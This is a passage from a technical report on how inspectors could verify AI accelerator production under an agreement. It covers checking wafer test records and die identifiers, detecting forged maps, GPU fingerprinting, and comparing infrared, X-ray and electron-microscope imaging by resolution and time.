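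A forger who scattered the right number of failures at random would therefore produce maps without the usual structure. The check would be weaker for large accelerators, because a pattern is hard to see in only 63 dies, and an inspector would have to combine many wafers. Tolani also cautions that the link between outline and defect type could be an artifact of the collection.

A repeated map is a reason to retest both wafers, but it does not prove forgery. If failures were random, two wafers with 19 failed dies out of 63 would almost never match by chance, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways to arrange the failures. But real failures are not random, and Tolani found 92 exact maps that occurred in both the training and test portions of the collection. On 14 other wafers, every die had failed, which leaves only one possible pattern for a given layout.

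### Checking one die against its record

Suppose an inspector has drawn a packaged chip with a readable identifier. The identifier leads to a lot, a wafer and a position on that wafer, and the inspector asks the fab for the wafer's map and full test file. The lot should be on the list the fab committed to before the draw, the product name should match the chip, and the position should hold a die that passed. The fab would need to explain a working chip from a position marked as a failure or from a wafer recorded as scrap.

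The coordinates may not match even if nobody has cheated. If one system counts columns from the left and another from the right, column 3 of an 11-column map becomes column 9, and the inspector looks up the wrong die. Sun (2026), in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, explains that the coordinates in test data depend on the prober, the machine that holds the wafer against the needles, and on its recipe. They probably don't match those in the E142 map. SEMI scheduled a vote for August and September 2026 on an addition to the standard for converting between the two. Until the conversion is routine, an inspector could read several dies from one wafer and find the map orientation that fits them all.

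The inspector also needs the complete file instead of a summary. Software from the instrument maker NI keeps the die-level records of every retest, but its wafer and bin summaries contain only the last result, according to NI's *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) Log (TSM)* (2026). A die that failed twice and then passed would look like an ordinary pass in the summary.

The next step is to retest the die and compare the measurements with those in the record. A bare die can go back under the original probe card, while a packaged chip needs a socket and a test program that accounts for the package. Temperature and voltage have to match those in the record.

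Comparing a die with its own earlier measurements is much more informative than comparing it with the normal range for its product. *Silicon Dating* (2020), a paper on detecting recycled chips, points out that new chips vary so widely that old ones don't stand out. It reports that the best non-destructive method based on electrical measurements correctly classified only 19.2% of recycled microcontrollers.

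Several measurements together can distinguish dies that no single measurement could. Suppose ten properties vary independently from die to die, and the tester's error is a tenth of that variation. The inspector accepts a reading if it differs from the record by at most three times the typical difference between two tests of the same die. The right die would pass all ten comparisons about 97% of the time. A different die of the same design would match any one reading about 23% of the time, but all ten only about once in two million. Real measurements are not independent, because a die with fast transistors tends to be fast throughout. The inspector would therefore need more than ten for the same reliability.

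Some differences are legitimate, because chips age with use and manufacturers can alter fuses after the first test. In one advisory, NVIDIA explained that its diagnostics program fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper accelerators (the H100's generation). The repair changes the device measurements that owners check to confirm a chip's identity and state, so some of those checks fail. An inspector would have to ask for repair records before treating a mismatch as a violation.

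Retesting dies that the fab recorded as failures could reveal a hidden surplus. In the earlier example, where a fab reports 32 good dies per wafer instead of 44, 12 of the 31 recorded failures are good. Retesting six recorded failures, each from a different wafer, would find at least one good die about 95% of the time. One good die would prove little, because manufacturers also discard working dies whose neighbours failed, suspecting that they will break early, but several would be harder to explain. The check works only if the packaging plant keeps its rejects, and a violator who has already removed the good dies would have to account for the empty places.

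The packaging plant's data can corroborate the fab's. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* explains that manufacturers already trace final test failures to a wafer, or to one area of it, to find the cause. Lee (2023), in *Machine Learning Improves Final Test Forecast for Semiconductor Fabs*, describes fabs sending tested wafers to outside companies for packaging and final test. If the two companies are independent, a false die count from the fab should not match the number the packager received.

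### Electrical evidence of where a chip was made

If a chip has no identifier, its electrical properties may still indicate its origin. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) distinguishes random variation, which differs between chips from the same wafer, from systematic variation, which depends on the fab. It proposes identifying a memory chip's manufacturer from the errors that appear when a computer reads the chip faster than its specification allows. For logic chips, Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak inferred transistor lengths and switching voltages and compared their distributions between fabs (*Techniques for foundry identification*, 2014).

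For *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues had 160 chips made to test the idea, 80 at one fab and two lots of 40 at another. One chip was defective, leaving 159. Each contained 512 small circuits for measuring resistance, capacitance and speed. A machine-learning classifier told chips from the two fabs apart with up to 98.7% accuracy, and chips from the second fab's two lots with up to 98.8%.

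The result for lots weakens the result for fabs, because all the chips from the first fab came from one lot. The classifier could have recognised that lot without learning anything general about the fab. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could be due to chance, since they had only three lots. They also acknowledge that the findings might not extend to processes other than the one they used, a 350-nanometre process that dates from 1995. Most commercial chips also don't contain their measuring circuits.

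In *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016) tested their method on a commercial 65-nanometre radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two fabs. The method detects how a particular fab's peculiarities affect a particular design, so it needs known examples of that design from the approved fab. An inspector could collect these for a declared accelerator. The method would not identify the source of an unfamiliar design, for which the physical structure of the die is a better guide.

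According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator) make small rounding deviations characteristic of their model. Measuring these deviations can expose a mislabelled product, but it can't distinguish a declared chip from an undeclared one of the same model, because both produce the same deviations.

### False records

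Chip manufacturers have falsified test records. The US Department of Justice alleged that Hughes, a defence contractor, left out some tests on microcircuits between early 1985 and at least January 1987. In the criminal case, prosecutors charged that employees had skipped tests, falsified paperwork and certified failed parts as good (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Hughes was then seeking to overturn its conviction. Another supplier, Natel Engineering, pleaded guilty to falsifying quality checks on military circuits and agreed to pay $2.2 million (*Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, Los Angeles Times, 1993). That investigation took more than five years.

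These companies wanted bad parts to look good, while a treaty violator would want accelerators to look like another product, or good dies to look like failures, and would have help from the people who run the testers. STDF offers limited protection against this. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) suggests using it to find unaccounted-for dies, and notes that an audit-trail record lists every change to a file, which could help catch insiders. But someone who controls the software can write a new file with a clean history. NI's *Customizing STDF PRR Field Values (TSM)* (2026) shows how the test software sets each part's identifier and coordinates, so these fields contain whatever the operator's system supplies.

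Convincing maps are also easy to generate. Engineers use generative models to make examples of rare defects for training classifiers. *Synthesized Multi-GFA Multi-bin Wafer Bin Map Dataset* uses a model trained on real factory maps to add detailed bin codes to the simple pass/fail maps of WM-811K. The model in *Image Synthesis with Single-type Patterns for Mixed-type Pattern Recognition* can produce combinations of defects that have not occurred before. Realistic-looking failures are therefore not enough for an inspector to treat a map as genuine.

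The best remedy is to make the fab commit to its test results the same way it commits to its list of lots. The tester could send the inspecting body a cryptographic hash of each wafer's results file as soon as it finishes the wafer. The fab could still commit to false results, but it could no longer adjust them after the draw.

The inspector then retests randomly chosen dies and compares them with the recorded results. If 70% of dies work and a forger invents a map with the same yield, a real die and its false entry will agree about 58% of the time by chance, but six retested dies would all agree only about 4% of the time. Comparing detailed measurements instead of pass/fail results would require fewer dies. The inspector could also check whether the records are consistent with each other. *Data-Efficient Prediction of Minimum Operating Voltage via Inter- and Intra-Wafer Variation Alignment*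 reports that measurements from the scribe lines correlate with the average operating voltage of a wafer's dies. A forger would have to reproduce that relationship across thousands of wafers.

A fab might instead test its accelerators honestly and file the results under another product's name. A retest with the accelerator's own program would match every measurement. To prevent this, the inspector should retest the wafer with the probe card and program of the declared product, using copies that the fab deposited earlier. An accelerator on a wafer declared as switches would normally fail immediately, because its contacts would be in different places. A determined violator could design an accelerator with the switch's contact pattern and deposit a program that passes both chips. Ruling that out would require an expert to review the program or a laboratory to examine the circuits.

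### Missing tests and identifiers

A violator could avoid creating test records by skipping wafer sort. The good dies would still work, but at a yield of 70%, nearly a third of the packages would contain a faulty die, and the violator would lose the expensive HBM in those packages. A company would rarely accept that cost, but a government in a hurry might. The violator could also ship whole wafers to a secret test site. Requiring the fab to account for every wafer it starts would expose either method, unless the fab never listed the wafers.

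Missing identifiers are easier to notice. An agreement could require an identifier in every accelerator and treat a blank chip as a violation. The rule could not cover unfinished wafers, because manufacturers write the identifier during testing. Some designs use visible marks instead. *Visual Identification of Semiconductor Dies* describes adding marks to the mask that show each die's position within the exposure field, or embossing coordinates across the whole wafer. A fab could make these marks before it could program fuses, but the marks in the mask would repeat in every exposure, so they could not identify a die on their own.

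Duplicate identifiers are harder to find, because each copy looks valid. Suppose the example fab makes 2.4 million declared accelerators a year, and a violator copies the identifiers of 100,000 of them onto undeclared chips. An inspector who read chips at random from the combined 2.5 million would need to read about 13,700 to have a 95% chance of finding both chips in at least one matching pair. Software could read the identifiers quickly across large data centres, but it would find no duplicates if the violator kept all the copies in a building that inspectors didn't know about.

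Physical fingerprints could make identifiers harder to copy, because they depend on manufacturing differences that nobody can set deliberately. *Process variation as die level traceability* (De Leersnyder, Dobbelaere and colleagues, 2022) is a patent on identifying chips by the variation in small devices on each one. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method for existing accelerators. A GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from one GPU to another. The program takes a starting number that changes how the race runs, so an owner can't simply replay an old answer.

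They ran it ten times with each of two starting numbers on 24 H200 GPUs, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. After registering eight of each ten runs, they matched the remaining runs to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The experiment is promising but much smaller than an agreement would require. Tee and Happel had to identify each GPU from a list of 24 that always included it. An inspector would have to search a list of millions and also recognise chips that were never registered, which requires setting a threshold for how close a match must be. Repeated runs on the same GPU occasionally differed widely, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes,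 and whether an adversary could simulate them.

The fingerprinting method needs a working GPU, so registration would have to happen after packaging. A die that disappeared between wafer sort and packaging would have no fingerprint on file. Inspectors could fill this gap by keeping the detailed wafer-sort measurements as a rough fingerprint, if they had watched the fab take them.

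## Identifying a die without destroying it

An image of a die gives an inspector evidence independent of the chipmaker's records. Some kinds of imaging leave the die intact, so the inspector can return it and examine far more samples than a laboratory could take apart. Speed matters as much as sharpness, because one instrument running day and night has about 12 hours per wafer if the inspecting body samples 720 wafers a year, as in the earlier example.

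A coarse image of the whole die, or a sharp image of any small part of it, may be enough to reveal a substituted design. Finding a single altered circuit requires a sharp image of the area that contains it.

### Die size and contacts

A package's markings are weak evidence of what is inside. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes opening memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity and finding a wide variety of chips.

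An inspector can measure the sides of a bare die and photograph its contacts, the metal pads or bumps that will connect it to the package. On a large processor, the contacts are usually at least tens of micrometres apart (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). At 10 µm per pixel, an image of an H100-sized die needs about eight million pixels, so one photograph from an ordinary camera is enough. The die needs no preparation.

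Packaging hides a die's contacts, but an X-ray machine like those that screen luggage can still show the die's outline and any wires that join it to the package. The image shows little of the circuits because, as Huang notes, silicon is nearly transparent to such X-rays. These measurements take seconds, but the outline, like the grid on a wafer, can't distinguish two large chips of the same size, and a violator could also copy the contacts.

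### The top layer of metal

An optical microscope viewing the front of a finished die shows mainly the top layer of wiring, because metal reflects visible light. The smallest separation it can resolve is about 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light (0.55 µm) and an NA of 0.8, this is 0.42 µm, which is fine enough for the top wires, the widest on the chip. An automated microscope with a 24-megapixel camera could image an H100-sized die in a few minutes, taking about 140 frames at 0.5 µm per pixel.

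The inspector could compare the result with the top layer in the declared layout file. A mismatch would suggest that the die is not the declared design, but a match would be only weak evidence that it is. According to Huang, the top layer is often a regular grid that distributes power and hides the logic underneath, and a violator could put a similar grid over a different circuit. Taking a wafer midway through production avoids this problem because the fab has not yet added the grid.

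### Infrared light through the back

Silicon turns from opaque to transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, just beyond the visible range. Infrared light can therefore pass through the silicon from the back of a chip and reflect off the lowest metal layers, next to the transistors. Huang photographed chips this way using 1,070 nm lamps and ordinary digital cameras with their infrared-blocking filters removed. The image is roughly a hundred times dimmer than one in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for it.

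Each pixel in these photographs covered between 1.1 and 1.9 µm. Huang could identify memory arrays, data converters and an area of general logic on a touchscreen controller 3.9 mm wide. The texture of the logic area varied with the density of its wiring, but individual logic gates were too small to see. Huang estimates that an infrared image could show the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on a chip from a process below 10 nm. Photographing an H100-sized die at 1.67 µm per pixel would take about 290 million pixels, or about 12 frames from a 24-megapixel camera.

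Large processors suit this method because packaging plants usually mount them face down, so the inspector can reach the back of the silicon by removing the cooler and any metal lid. Huang notes that manufacturers already thin and polish the back of such chips to help them shed heat. A whole wafer is harder to image because it is still about 0.775 mm thick. By Huang's figures, 0.3 mm of silicon passes about 10% of the light at 1,000 nm, so a whole wafer would pass only about 0.3%. A longer wavelength and a purpose-built infrared camera would solve that, but would reduce the resolution somewhat. They wouldn't help with chips that carry their power wiring on the back, such as those made with Intel's 18A process, because the metal blocks the light.

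Sharper infrared images take much longer to record. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) puts the resolution limit of an ordinary lens at about 750 nm. A solid immersion lens, a silicon hemisphere held against the back of the chip, improves this to between 100 and 150 nm but covers only a small area at a time. A scanning microscope that records a million points a second would need about 23 hours to sample an H100-sized die every 100 nm, and 94 days to sample it every 10 nm.

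Adato and colleagues propose identifying gates by how they reflect light instead of by their shape. Each type of gate has its own arrangement of short wires, which reflects some wavelengths and polarisations more strongly than others. In simulations with six types of gate from a 45 nm process, five measurements per gate identified the type with nearly 90% accuracy. Measuring every micrometre-sized spot on an H100-sized die once would take about 14 minutes, so all five measurements would take a little over an hour.

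The simulation doesn't apply directly to current accelerators, whose gates are several times smaller, so each spot would blend the light from several gates. But an inspector might be able to check a die without identifying its gates, by comparing its pattern of colours with that of a die already known to match the declared design.

Infrared imaging is probably the best quick check of which design a die carries. A violator would have to arrange an accelerator's memory and logic like those of the declared product to defeat it, which would constrain the design far more than copying the product's contacts. Huang warns that with a proprietary chip, outsiders don't know what they are looking for. A treaty inspector would be better placed because they could compare the die with a declared layout.

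### X-ray tomography in a laboratory

X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so they can show every layer of a chip. In tomography, software combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, as in a hospital CT scan. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, report that commercial machines typically have a resolution between 300 nm and 1 µm. They judge that the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories.

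An instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gets finer detail by placing the X-ray source almost against the circuit. An electron beam strikes a platinum film on the back of the sample, in a spot less than 100 nm across. The platinum gives off X-rays, which spread out through the circuit to a detector 256 mm away. Because the spot is only about 10 µm from the circuit, the circuit's shadow on the detector is magnified about 25,000 times.

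The team imaged about 1,200 µm³ of a chip made in a 130 nm process, tilting it to seven angles, in just over 10 hours. They reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nm and could clearly see wires 160 nm wide. Imaging the same region with their previous detector had taken more than 200 hours, and they found that less than two hours of the new data would have given a comparable image.

This instrument is far from able to image an H100-sized die. If the die's circuitry is 10 µm deep, it fills 8.1 billion µm³, nearly seven million times the volume imaged. Its finest wires are also only tens of nanometres apart, too close for the instrument to separate.

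The preparation also removes much of the chip. Fonseca and colleagues used a sample with only six layers of circuitry left and less than 9 µm of silicon behind them. Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier stage of the same work in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* and acknowledge that the chip stops working during preparation. They call the method non-destructive in the sense that a laboratory can repeat the measurement.

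### X-ray ptychography at a synchrotron

The sharpest X-ray images of chips come from synchrotrons, building-sized machines that accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light and bend their path with magnets so that they emit intense X-rays. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest structures, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in small steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps its neighbours. At each step the X-rays scatter off the wires and interfere, and a detector records the resulting diffraction pattern. Because of the overlaps, every point on the sample affects several patterns, which lets software work out the structure that best fits them all. Repeating the scan at many angles produces a 3D image.

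*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes the first test, which used a $50 Intel processor made in a 22 nm process. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 µm, so the team cut out a pillar 10 µm wide. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* notes that this preparation was destructive even though the imaging was not.

The team then developed laminography, which doesn't require a pillar. The chip lies tilted in the beam and turns about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so the X-rays always pass through its thin dimension at an angle. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, describe two scans of a chip from a 16 nm process. A coarse scan at 500 nm resolution covered a square 0.3 mm wide in 30 hours, and a fine scan at 19 nm covered a circle 40 µm across in 60 hours. To test whether software could find a discrepancy, they put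 a false wiring pattern into a copy of the layout file, and the software located it.

Laminography still requires grinding the back of the die down to a few tens of micrometres first. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) gives a beam angle of 61 degrees from the perpendicular to the chip, which makes the path through the silicon about twice its thickness. In an unthinned die, that path would be about 1.6 mm, more than 50 times the penetration depth, so practically no X-rays would emerge.

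In a 2024 *Nature* paper, a team led by Tomas Aidukas at the Swiss institute published a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 4 nm, sharp enough to show individual transistors in a commercial 7 nm chip. The previous record, from 2017, was about 15 nm. The team found that the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure, so they replaced long exposures with bursts of short ones, used software to sort these by beam position, and added together those that matched. A second algorithm let them image samples up to ten times thicker than would normally stay in focus.

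The new method collected 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times the earlier rate. A resolution element is the smallest volume the image can distinguish, here a cube 4 nm on each side. The sample was again a pillar, this time less than 5 µm across. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. At 14,000 elements a second, 40 hours of imaging covers about 130 µm³, roughly the volume of a cube 5 µm on each side.

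### The time needed for a whole die

The same rate gives an estimate for an H100-sized die with 10 µm of circuitry:

- Volume of the circuitry: 814 mm² × 10 µm = 8.14 × 10⁹ µm³
- Volume of one element: (0.004 µm)³ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ µm³
- Number of elements: about 1.27 × 10¹⁷
- Time at 14,000 a second: about 9.1 × 10¹² seconds, or 290,000 years

Coarser X-ray images are faster to take, but extending any of the published scans described here to the whole die would still take decades or longer.

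| Method | Resolution | Region imaged | Time taken | Time for an H100-sized die at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, coarse | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours | 31 years |
| Laminography, fine | 19 nm | circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Laboratory tomography | 75–80 nm | 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours | 7,700 years |
| Ptychography of a pillar | 4 nm | about 130 µm³ | 40 hours | 290,000 years |

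Levi and Aeppli expect better synchrotrons and X-ray optics to eventually increase the usable flux 10,000-fold. They calculate that laminography could then survey a square centimetre at 250 nm in under 30 hours. At that rate, an H100-sized die would take about ten days, and one instrument could examine about 36 a year. The instrument would also need a larger stage, since the existing one scans at most 12 by 12 mm. At 4 nm, the same increase in flux would reduce the scan time from 290,000 years to 29 at best.

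Some of this improvement is under way. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory shorten the 40-hour scan to one hour. But the Paul Scherrer Institute has since had to postpone installing mirrors on the beamline, and while still commissioning the equipment, it reported that it could not yet establish the beamline's performance. The US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produces a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day. On a microelectronics sample, it resolved details smaller than 20 nm in three dimensions.

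Other groups are trying to collect less data. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, concede that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and plan to save time by exploiting chips' flat layers. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Novel AI Method Sharpens 3D X-ray Vision* describes software that can reconstruct a chip when a significant part of the X-ray data is missing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne, another US national laboratory, found the boundary between two regions of a chip by using live images to decide where to scan next. That would help an inspector who knows which feature to look for more than one searching for a hidden circuit that could be anywhere on the die.

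### Whether the chip still works

Photographing a chip in visible or infrared light doesn't harm it. Manufacturers routinely X-ray packaged chips to check their solder joints, at doses far below those of a high-resolution scan.

A die can also keep working after its back is thinned, because the transistors and wires are all near the front. Engineers who investigate failed chips often thin them and then switch them on, and the memory dies stacked in HBM are only tens of micrometres thick. But a large die that thin cracks easily and spreads heat poorly, so a customer probably wouldn't accept it. Removing layers of wiring from the front, as in the laboratory tomography, permanently disables the chip.

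High-resolution X-ray scans can also damage a die's transistors. The radiation can leave charge trapped in a transistor's insulating layers and change the voltage at which it switches, and sharper images need larger doses. The Department of Energy describes radiation damage as a particular concern for microelectronic chips. Holler and colleagues say that software can correct the image for small deformations during a scan, but this does not repair the transistors. An inspector should assume that the die is no longer fit for sale unless electrical tests before and after the scan show otherwise.

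### Checks that fit into 12 hours

Measuring the die, photographing its top layer and imaging its back in infrared would together take well under an hour of instrument time. One laboratory could do all three on each of the 720 samples and reserve the more expensive methods for dies that look wrong.

X-ray scans of small regions could also become fast enough for hundreds of samples a year if an hour per image becomes normal. Scanning one region would usually expose a substituted design, provided the inspector chose the region after the fab presented the die. But preparing each die would take additional time, and infrared imaging can check for substitution more cheaply.

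Altered circuits are much harder to find. Even if the inspector knew that any change had to be in a 0.1 mm² security circuit, imaging that circuit at 4 nm would take about 35 years at the 2024 rate, or nearly 11 months if the Swiss upgrade delivers its full 40-fold gain. Huang considers one proposed attack invisible to infrared light, ptychography and electron microscopes. It alters only a transistor's doping, the traces of other elements that control how the transistor conducts. Holler and colleagues suggest, however, that their X-ray microscope could detect those elements by their fluorescence. For most altered circuits, an inspector would do better to destroy the die and use an electron microscope.

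## Taking a die apart layer by layer

An electron microscope can resolve every wire on an advanced chip, but it shows little beneath the surface. To examine a whole die, a laboratory has to expose one layer, photograph it, remove it and start on the next. This process, called delayering, destroys the die.

The term "destructive physical analysis" usually refers to a much simpler check, in which makers of military and space electronics open a few parts from each lot to inspect the workmanship. The US military standard MIL-STD-1580 covers this analysis, and MIL-STD-883 describes many of the individual tests for microchips. Technicians X-ray the part, test its seal for leaks, open it, pull on the bond wires until they break, push the die off its mount, and look for thin spots in the metal with an electron microscope. They don't need to know what the circuit does, so a well-made undeclared accelerator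 would pass.

In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) distinguish between teardowns, which identify a system's components, technology analysis, which measures a chip's materials and dimensions, and circuit extraction, which recovers its gates and wiring. Extraction takes by far the most work. A treaty inspector would need to know about the circuit, but one looking only for a substituted design can stop long before extracting all of it.

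### Opening the package and cutting a cross-section

Laboratories can examine a die from an unpackaged wafer directly, but they must first remove a packaged die from its package. They dissolve most plastic packages with acid, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Some advanced packages hold several dies under one metal lid, which the laboratory mills off. For leading accelerators, the laboratory must also separate the die from the base it shares with the memory stacks.

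The laboratory then often sacrifices one die by cutting straight down through all its layers. The cut edge shows how thick each layer is and what it is made of, which helps the laboratory choose how to remove it. The same measurements can help identify the manufacturing process.

### Removing the layers

Laboratories remove material by dissolving it in a liquid, grinding or polishing it away, or eroding it with plasma or an ion beam. Polishing is the established method, but *Combining a Nanoprobing Setup with PFIB Sample Deprocessing* (2019) reports that it sometimes leaves an uneven surface or smears the small structures of recent chips. Laboratories must also repeatedly move the sample to a microscope to check progress. They have therefore begun to use xenon ion beams with etching gases, which give them more control over where to stop.

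Stopping at the right depth is difficult because the thinnest layers are only a few tens of nanometres thick. Exposing one of them across a die 33 mm long requires a surface flat to about one part in a million. Removing too little material leaves the wires hidden under the layer above, while removing too much destroys them. Karadağ and colleagues list several ways to tell when to stop, including inspecting the surface with an optical or electron microscope and measuring the ultraviolet light it emits under the ion beam.

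Different parts of a die also wear away at different speeds. An argon ion beam can remove layers across the full area of a 10 nm chip, but regions full of capacitors erode more slowly than the logic around them, leaving patches of the layer above in place.

A laboratory can start from either side of the die. From the front, it reaches the thick upper wires first and the transistors last, so any unevenness can build up over many layers before it gets to the transistors. From the back, it removes plain silicon and reaches the transistors and finest wires first. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, needed only the layer that holds the logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers use to build a chip. They milled away most of the silicon, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells.

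In *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* (2017), Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues thinned a processor by machine to within one or two micrometres of its transistors, then switched to an ion beam. By varying the dose across a window 0.8 mm square, they exposed everything from the transistor contacts to the third metal layer. They found that this approach needed less manual levelling, but an H100-sized die has nearly 1,300 times the area of that window.

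### Photographing a layer in tiles

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) moves a fine beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come off each point. For metal layers, laboratories usually record the beam electrons that bounce back, because metal returns more of them than the surrounding insulation does. For transistor gates, they record the slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface, which show its relief.

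Each image covers a small tile of the layer, and software joins the tiles into a mosaic. Hepp and colleagues give a typical figure of up to 1,000 images per layer, but a large accelerator would need far more. If each image is 10,000 pixels square and each pixel covers 5 nm, a tile is 50 µm wide. With a 10% overlap between neighbours, an 814 mm² layer takes about 400,000 tiles.

The software places each tile by matching the strips where it overlaps its neighbours. Small errors add up over a large die. A row along the 33 mm side has more than 700 joins, and if each is off by 5 nm in a random direction, the far end of the row will typically be off by about 135 nm, or nearly five times the finest wire spacing. Better programs reduce this error by adjusting many tiles together. Better microscopes also help. *3D SEM image mosaics stitched over large areas and in 3D*, from the equipment maker Raith,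 describes a stage that tracks its position with a laser, so the software can locate each pixel even across square centimetres.

The laboratory then stacks the mosaics. It picks matching points on adjacent layers and warps one image until the points line up, so that each via meets the right wires above and below.

### The time needed to image a die

On a chip from a five-nanometre process, the finest wires repeat about every 28 nm, so each is about 14 nm wide. With 5 nm pixels, each wire is about three pixels across, which is close to the minimum for telling it from its neighbours. At this pixel size, one layer of an 814 mm² die has 3.3 × 10¹³ pixels. A single beam that records 100 million pixels a second would take 3.8 days to image the layer, not counting the time to move between tiles, refocus or retake bad images. At one byte per pixel, the layer would fill 33 terabytes.

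Suppose ten layers need this resolution: the transistors, their contacts, and the lowest wires and vias. Another ten layers have wider wires, so 20 nm pixels are enough, and each layer takes about six hours. Imaging all twenty layers of one die would take 40 days. In the earlier example of a year's sampling, imaging one die from each of the 72 wafers drawn from declared accelerators would occupy eight such microscopes for the whole year.

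Published work has been much slower. Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to image the cell layer of a 0.962 mm² 28 nm chip, and about 53 hours for a 1.052 mm² 40 nm chip. *Large Area Automated Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits* (Principe, Russell and colleagues, 2019) calculates that, at an assumed 1.5 microseconds per pixel, imaging one layer of a 1 cm² die would take 2.9 days with 24 nm pixels and 18 days with 10 nm pixels.

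Noise is the main reason for the difference. A typical beam carries about a nanoampere, which puts only about 60 electrons into each pixel at 100 million pixels a second. That number varies randomly by about 13%, enough to make a wire hard to distinguish from a gap. At 1.5 microseconds per pixel, each pixel receives over 9,000 electrons, and the variation falls to about 1%. A stronger beam would supply more electrons but is harder to focus finely.

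Microscopes with many beams avoid this trade-off, because each beam can spend longer on a pixel while the machine as a whole works faster. ZEISS, a German maker of optical equipment, says its 91-beam model images a square millimetre with 4 nm pixels in under two minutes. Nickell and Zeidler (2019), in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, tested a larger version on a delayered graphics processor. It recorded 1.7 billion 5 nm pixels in 0.6 seconds.

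The table shows these figures scaled to a die of 814 mm². It leaves out delayering, and the multi-beam times also leave out most of the overheads.

| Microscope | Basis | One layer | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast beam | 100 million 5 nm pixels a second | 3.8 days | 38 days |
| One slow beam | Principe and colleagues' 1.5 microseconds per pixel, at 5 nm | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Scan of a 28 nm chip | Puschner and colleagues' 36 hours for 0.962 mm² | 3.5 years | 35 years |
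| 91 beams | ZEISS's two minutes per mm², at 4 nm | 27 hours | 11 days |
| 331 beams | Nickell and Zeidler's 0.6 seconds per image, at 5 nm | 3.2 hours | 1.3 days |

The last row is optimistic because the 331-beam microscope would need about 19,000 steps to cover the die. If moving and settling took one second per step, each layer would take another five hours. Even so, a suitable electron microscope could image the important layers of a large accelerator in days, far faster than any published X-ray scan.

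A laboratory can also collect less data. Principe, Russell and colleagues suggest scanning a fraction of the points and reconstructing the rest with software, which they estimate could cut imaging time as much as fivefold. This is risky when looking for a deliberate change, because the software fills the gaps with what a chip would normally look like. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022), in *EVHA*, propose a quick coarse scan of the whole area followed by a fine scan of the parts that matter. They aimed to scan a 22 nm chip 4 mm square in less than a day, about ten times faster than existing methods. At that rate, one layer of an H100-sized die would take 51 days.

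If the inspector needs to check only a 0.1 mm² security circuit, each layer has four billion pixels. Even the slow beam in the table would image ten layers in about 17 hours, which is less time than delayering would take.

### Working on several copies at once

Baker and colleagues' proposal to speed up analysis by working in parallel has three parts, which a laboratory could combine.

The laboratory could strip each of several copies of the die to a different layer and photograph them all at the same time. In the 20-layer example, imaging would then take 3.8 days instead of 40, but would require 20 dies and 20 microscopes. Using several copies also leaves more room for error in delayering, because each copy has to yield only one clean surface. An inspector who draws a whole wafer would easily have enough dies, since it holds about 63. After packaging, the same approach would destroy 20 finished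 accelerators and their memory. The laboratory would have to check that all the copies carry the same design, which it could do with infrared images before destroying them.

Baker and colleagues also suggest photographing the same layer on several chips at once, because a laboratory needs more than one sample to remove noise. Extra copies also help with dust and damage. If defects hide a random 0.1% of the layer on each copy, two copies will both be unreadable at about one point in a million. Defects that come from the design, such as the slow-wearing capacitors, will be in the same place on every copy.

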